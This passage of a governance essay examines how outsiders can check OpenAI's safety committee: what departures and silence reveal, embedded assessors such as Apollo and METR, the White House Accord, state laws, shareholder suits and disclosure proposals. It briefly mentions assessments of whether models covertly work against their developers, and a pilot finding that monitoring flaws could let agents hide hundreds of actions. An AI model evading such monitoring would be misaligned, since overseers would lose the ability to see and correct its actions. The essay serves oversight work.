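A former committee member bound by a confidentiality agreement could still say that a launch was reckless, but might not be allowed to describe the test result behind that opinion. Outsiders would then have to decide whether to trust the member's judgement without seeing the evidence. Kolter has already cited confidentiality in declining to say whether the SSC had halted a release.

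A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even true criticism that uses only public facts. If it also forbids people to mention that it exists, outsiders cannot tell whether a former member who stays silent has no complaints or is forbidden to voice them.

Owning shares can discourage people from criticizing a company even without a non-disparagement clause, because they lose money if the company's value falls. The pressure can be greater at a private company, where people often cannot sell their shares until the company arranges or permits a sale. OpenAI's old exit agreements had a non-disparagement clause, and critics risked losing their vested shares. The company later said it had never enforced those terms, but employees deciding whether to speak could not have known that it wouldn't.

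Those agreements applied to employees. The public does not know what SSC members have agreed to say or not say after they leave. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, which removes one reason to stay quiet, but they could still owe it confidentiality.

Such terms change what an outsider should infer from silence. Suppose, in the invented example, that nine out of ten people who would have protested leave without explanation because of the terms. Protests become a tenth as common under both weak and sound oversight, so the likelihood ratio is still 10 and a protest still raises the estimate to 81%. A year without a protest now leaves it at almost exactly 30%. Because unexplained exits now include most of the would-be protesters, the chance of one rises to 24.5% under weak oversight and to about 15.5% under sound oversight, and one such exit raises the estimate to about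 40% instead of 36%.

A protest despite these terms can also be more credible, because the person accepted a financial loss to make it. Daniel Kokotajlo's decision to give up his OpenAI equity is good evidence that he meant his criticism, but weaker evidence that he was right.

### What doesn't carry over to AI developers

The research on listed companies mostly measures financial trouble, which directors are well placed to foresee. They approve the accounts, and an audit committee may know about an irregularity months before investors do. But a dangerous model can surprise everyone. OpenAI's managers say they learned of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face only when the victim told them, so a member of the SSC could hardly have foreseen it and resigned. A lack of departures before an accident is therefore even less reassuring at an AI developer than at an ordinary company.

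The reasons for leaving also differ. Retirement explains many departures from ordinary boards, and a model can allow for it. AI oversight bodies recruit from a small group of experts whom governments, research institutes and rival developers also want. These experts can leave early for ordinary reasons, such as another job, and Fahlenbrach's method would count many of their exits as surprises. An unexplained exit from an AI safety committee should therefore be weaker evidence than one from an ordinary board.

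Ordinary directors worry that a public protest will cost them future board seats, but an AI safety researcher might gain respect among colleagues by resigning on principle. Protests could then be more common at AI developers, including at some with sound oversight, which would make each one weaker evidence of poor oversight. But a researcher who thinks the work is important may stay on a weak committee to try to improve it. There are too few cases to tell which effect is larger.

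Share prices are little help either. A private developer has no daily share price to show how investors reacted to a departure. A listed developer's price would reflect expected profits, so it might rise when a director who kept delaying launches leaves.

### What a departure does to the committee

One resignation can change the outcome of a vote on a committee as small as the SSC, which has five members. Suppose three members favor halting a model, two oppose it, and one of the three resigns before the vote. If the committee decides by simple majority, the default for board committees under Delaware law, the vote is tied two to two and the halt fails. The Foundation's board can then fill the empty seat, and the new member would decide the next close vote. A member who resigns in protest could therefore strengthen the outside case against a launch while removing the vote that would have stopped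 it.

If the committee usually agrees, losing a member's expertise may matter more than losing their vote. If Kolter or Christiano left, the SSC would have only one AI researcher. Replacing that expertise could be hard, since many qualified people work for OpenAI or a competitor.

Research on directors' deaths supports the idea that losing some board members does much more harm than losing others. Fahlenbrach and colleagues describe a study by Nguyen and Nielsen of 108 sudden deaths, after which share prices fell on average. The typical death had no clear effect, and the average fall came mainly from cases in which the director had been particularly important to the board.

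A dissenting member also gives up access by leaving. Members can ask for the original test results, question managers and record objections, but after resigning they can only describe what they already knew, subject to any confidentiality terms. This is a good reason not to resign over every lost vote, so someone may stay on a committee while thinking it is failing. Fahlenbrach and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that directors who leave to protect their reputations do so when a troubled company needs them most.

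### Larry Summers and Axon's ethics panel

Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025. A congressional committee had just released emails showing his contact with Jeffrey Epstein, a convicted sex offender, and Summers was withdrawing from his other public commitments.

The emails would have come out whether OpenAI's oversight was strong or weak, so the likelihood ratio for Summers's departure is close to 1. Someone who knew only the date he left might have suspected a dispute over safety, because OpenAI had completed its restructuring a few weeks earlier. Fahlenbrach and colleagues point out that when a director leaves several boards at once, the cause may have nothing to do with problems at any one company. Summers withdrew from other roles at the same time, which fits that pattern.

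His exit had little direct effect on safety oversight, because he was not a member of the SSC, but it removed a director who could vote on the committee's membership and powers. He had also helped oversee the outside review of Altman's dismissal, so the board lost someone who knew more about that episode than the public did.

By contrast, nine members of Axon's ethics panel, well over half, resigned in 2022 and said publicly that they were leaving because of the company's plan for Taser-equipped drones in schools. Axon had announced the plan after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Most of the panel had recently advised against even a limited trial of such drones with the police.

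The resignations are strong evidence that Axon did not treat the panel's advice as a limit on what it could do. A personal quarrel is an unlikely explanation, because so many members gave the same specific reason. But much of this was already clear from Axon's own announcement. The resignations mainly showed how serious the members thought the breach was, and that most of them no longer believed they could change the company's behaviour from inside.

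Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. The panel's objections and the threat of mass resignation probably contributed, though the plan had also drawn wide public criticism. The members therefore seem to have influenced Axon more by leaving than by advising it. They could use that influence only once, because resigning also ended their say in what Axon proposed next.

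## What would let outsiders check the committee's work?

No existing check would reliably show the public that the board or management had overruled OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on a launch. An outsider would also want to know if managers had kept important facts from the committee, or if the people most likely to object had left or become afraid to speak. OpenAI's new outside assessors could make it harder to keep facts from the committee. State laws and shareholder lawsuits can expose some failures, but mostly after something has gone wrong.

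### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access to a developer's internal models, records or staff. OpenAI has worked with outside evaluators for years, and its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described their job as confirming its claims about capabilities and safeguards or adding evidence to them. But AI companies usually brought outsiders in shortly before a launch, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. That is too late to catch misbehavior during training or internal use.

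On 12 September 2026, Altman promised that OpenAI would embed independent evaluators, as Anthropic had already pledged to do, and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports which of the four OpenAI will pay.

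| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Publication | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, which OpenAI can ask to redact | Yes |
| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Yes |
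| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is still under discussion | Versions of the model, and training, test and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential details | No, but it may accept computing credits |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | Six weeks with selected models, tests, results, safety documents and approved staff | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only in-house | No, but it may accept computing credits |

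Goodfire's work looks the least like an audit, and thezvi compares it to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

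OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In a dispute, Apollo's main recourse is to say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm a finding, and to explain how refusals and redactions limited its conclusions.

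These terms are better than those of an earlier pilot. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

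### Is this "employee-like access"?

OpenAI's outside assessors seem to have less access than an employee, who can talk to colleagues without asking permission and read what they write to each other. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack.

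Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni said that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Both men are in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support them on this point.

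Lack of time may limit outsiders as much as lack of access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a neutral critic, but OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's new study would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

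OpenAI answers that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Four months of work by six people is also far more than six days, and no law forced OpenAI to accept it.

OpenAI says the SSC will have access to the full reports and can talk to the assessors directly. This term drew little attention, but it is probably the most valuable one for the committee because it would provide information that doesn't depend on managers' summaries. If managers told the SSC that monitoring of in-house agents works well, while Apollo found that it misses attempts at sabotage, the committee could see the contradiction and question both sides. However, OpenAI would still have decided what Apollo could examine.

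Apollo's published report might show the public that monitoring was weak, but not what managers had told the SSC or how it responded. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The closest is a follow-up study that OpenAI and Transluce plan for early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. If it covered the SSC's part in one of those decisions, outsiders might learn whether the committee had seen the relevant results.

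The assessors are unlikely to reveal that the committee has lost its critics. An employee who is afraid to criticise OpenAI will not feel much safer talking to someone from an OpenAI-approved list, and one who is not on the list has to accept that the company will find out.

Anthropic proposed embedding evaluators before OpenAI did, but TecnoAndroid reported in mid-November that OpenAI seemed to be the first to act. Anthropic's pledge has therefore produced no comparable terms against which to judge OpenAI's.

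### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks for:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
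2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" that oversees the work and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The last layer describes a committee much like the SSC, but with more sources of information. Under the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee should receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised that company leadership would brief the SSC. Reports from three sources are harder to distort than one briefing, provided managers don't edit them first.

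The accord also covers training, where the SSC's power to order a stop is uncertain. But it gives the committee only the task of making sure that problems are fixed, and does not mention a power to halt anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine, as OpenAI has done with its four assessors. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors' work supports its commitments under the accord.

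The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that ignored its committee would not have to tell anyone. Outsiders can at least check whether the committees exist. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had no publicly documented board committee for model safety before their executives signed, so each should now be able to name one and list its members.

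### What state laws require

Since January 2026, SB 53, a California AI safety law, has required large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including the internal governance that makes sure staff follow the rules. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for this law.

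A published framework lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its behaviour, but it describes only the procedure, not what happened when the company used it. A developer could comply with its framework even if its board overruled the safety committee twice in a year, as long as the framework had never promised that the committee's decision would be final.

SB 53 does more for employees who want to warn directors. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations of the law. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share that report with the accused.

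The quarterly rule makes it harder for managers to keep directors uninformed. At OpenAI it seems to apply to the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company, whose board includes three SSC members. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, is not on that board, but under the 2025 memoranda he should receive the safety information it gets. A warning should therefore reach most of the committee within about three months, which is soon enough to influence a long training project, but a model could be on sale by then.

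SB 53 also bans retaliation against safety staff who report such dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not give the same protection to staff who talk to journalists or to evaluators such as METR, the kind of contact OpenAI reportedly objected to in October. The protection covers employees whose job involves managing severe risks, so an outside director such as Kolter would not qualify.

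Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring audits from 2028. But an auditor who checks only that a company completed each step of its policy could approve a launch even if managers had given the safety committee a misleading briefing. To catch this, the auditor would have to compare the briefing with the test results that staff had at the time.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies and publish annual reports. An early report gives directors and officials a date from which to ask who knew what. But neither deadline helps while a developer is unaware of an incident, and OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim days later.

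### Could shareholders sue over poor oversight?

Lawsuits under Delaware corporate law can reveal more about a board than any of these state laws, because plaintiffs can obtain its minutes. In a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company, Delaware's Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that brings important risks to their attention. Directors can break this duty by having no such system, or by having one and consciously ignoring its warnings. Plaintiffs have to show bad faith, not just poor judgement, and most of these suits fail.

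*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best-known exception. Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the lawsuit, managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations and that managers had kept directors informed about operations in general. The court did not accept this as a substitute for board oversight of the company's most important risk.

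The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The plaintiffs alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court allowed the main claims to proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Neither case reached a trial, so no court found that the directors had acted in bad faith.

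Model safety is probably as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. A Delaware developer whose board had no regular process for overseeing safety would be in a weak position after a disaster. OpenAI has the SSC, so a plaintiff would have trouble arguing that it had no oversight system, and would instead have to show that directors knew about warnings and ignored them. The directors would have a defence if managers had kept the warnings from them. The Caremark duty therefore does little about a committee that exists but doesn't know what is going on.

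OpenAI's structure makes it harder still to sue over the SSC. Stockholders can sue a company's directors on the company's behalf, but the SSC belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with no stockholders. Investors in OpenAI Group PBC could sue its directors, including the three who are also on the SSC, but only for what they did or failed to do as PBC directors. For an ordinary Caremark claim, those investors should not need the 2% minimum stake that applies to suits over a public benefit corporation's stated purpose.

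The Foundation could press for such a suit, but the two boards overlap so much that most of its directors would be deciding whether to seek a suit against themselves. Because the attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities, they are better placed to challenge the Foundation's directors. An outsider harmed by one of OpenAI's models could sue for the damage, but could not enforce the directors' duty of oversight.

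Investors would also be suing over the company's financial losses, and any damages would go to the company. If a dangerous launch cost it nothing, they would have little to claim. Even when a suit succeeds, the minutes come out long after the decision.

### Publishing the committee's decisions

The SSC could publish a short record for each major model stating when it reviewed the model, what it decided, how each member voted, and whether the board or management later changed the outcome. This would be the most direct way to reveal that someone had overruled the committee. The record would not need to include test results or the members' reasons.

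Full minutes would show more, but there are serious objections to publishing them. They could describe a weakness in a model before OpenAI had fixed it, or reveal a new design to competitors. Members might also speak less freely if they expected the press to quote them. The Federal Reserve has a comparable problem, because disclosing its discussions early could move markets. It publishes how members of its rate-setting committee voted, waits three weeks to publish minutes and withholds full transcripts for about five years. The SSC could similarly publish votes soon after a launch and withhold anything about security until it was out of date.

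Outsiders may learn little from a vote if disagreements are settled beforehand. Managers who expected to lose could withdraw a model, and members could resolve their differences privately and vote unanimously. If OpenAI published each year how many delays and safeguards the SSC had requested, and how many of those requests it accepted, outsiders could see some of this. Kolter has already testified that the committee formally requested delays, so publishing the numbers seems unlikely to endanger anyone.

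Published votes would not show that managers had kept information from the committee, because a unanimous approval looks the same whether the members saw all the evidence or half of it.

### Asking members why they left

The SSC could require each departing member to say publicly whether management refused to give them information they asked for, whether anyone overruled a committee decision, and whether a disagreement about safety contributed to their leaving.

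Asking departing members specific questions is better than inviting them to explain why they left, because directors rarely volunteer a disagreement, as experience with the disclosure rule for listed companies shows. A member who leaves "for personal reasons" can stay silent about a dispute without lying. If asked directly whether there was a dispute, that member could not deny it without lying, and a refusal to answer would itself be a warning.

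OpenAI could reasonably object that one bitter member could damage the company with an accusation it could not rebut without revealing secrets. The company could answer in public where possible, and both sides could send the confidential details to the attorneys general. OpenAI would also have to waive any contract terms that prevented honest answers. Members could still slant their answers to protect colleagues, and their statements could not affect a launch that had already happened. The statements would be more useful if members who stayed answered the same questions every year.

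### An internal audit team and independent staff

Large companies often have an internal audit team that checks whether their controls work and reports to directors instead of to the managers who run those controls. Jonas Schuett has argued that developers of the most capable models need one. It could find safeguards that are documented but not in use, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers.

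At OpenAI, internal auditors could compare the original test results for one launch with the version that reached the SSC. They would be company employees with the necessary clearance, so the risk of leaks would be lower than with outsiders. Such checks would make it much harder to keep the committee uninformed, and might give nervous staff someone to talk to outside their management chain.

Schuett accepts that internal audit slows companies down and that managers can capture it, for example because auditors hope for promotion. The SSC could reduce the risk of capture by deciding who leads the audit team, how much its members are paid and whether the team can be cut. The team would also need people who understand AI research, since an auditor who can only check that forms are signed would not notice a badly designed test.

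The committee could also hire a few technical staff of its own, paid by the Foundation, which could easily afford them. Auditors look for failures in a process, while these staff could read results before a meeting, suggest questions and ask for another test. They might still be former OpenAI employees, or hope to work there later, and they would need access to some of the company's most sensitive systems.

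Any arrangement that gives more people access raises a real security concern. Reuters reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals, according to CNA. To guard against this in the summer pilot, OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. The same precautions would work for the SSC's own staff. They are less suitable for confidential interviews, which would not be confidential with a company escort present.

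Internal auditors and committee staff would mainly help the SSC, and outsiders would still have to trust it. An outside auditor could remove much of that need for trust by examining the committee's records for a few launches each year. The auditor would read the staff's results, the briefing and the decision, and interview employees without managers present. It would then publish whether the committee received every important finding, whether anyone overruled it, and whether staff who disagreed had a way to reach it. The answers would contain no model designs or attack methods. OpenAI could fairly object that "important" is a matter of judgement and that yes-or-no answers leave out a lot, but the public currently has no such answers at all.
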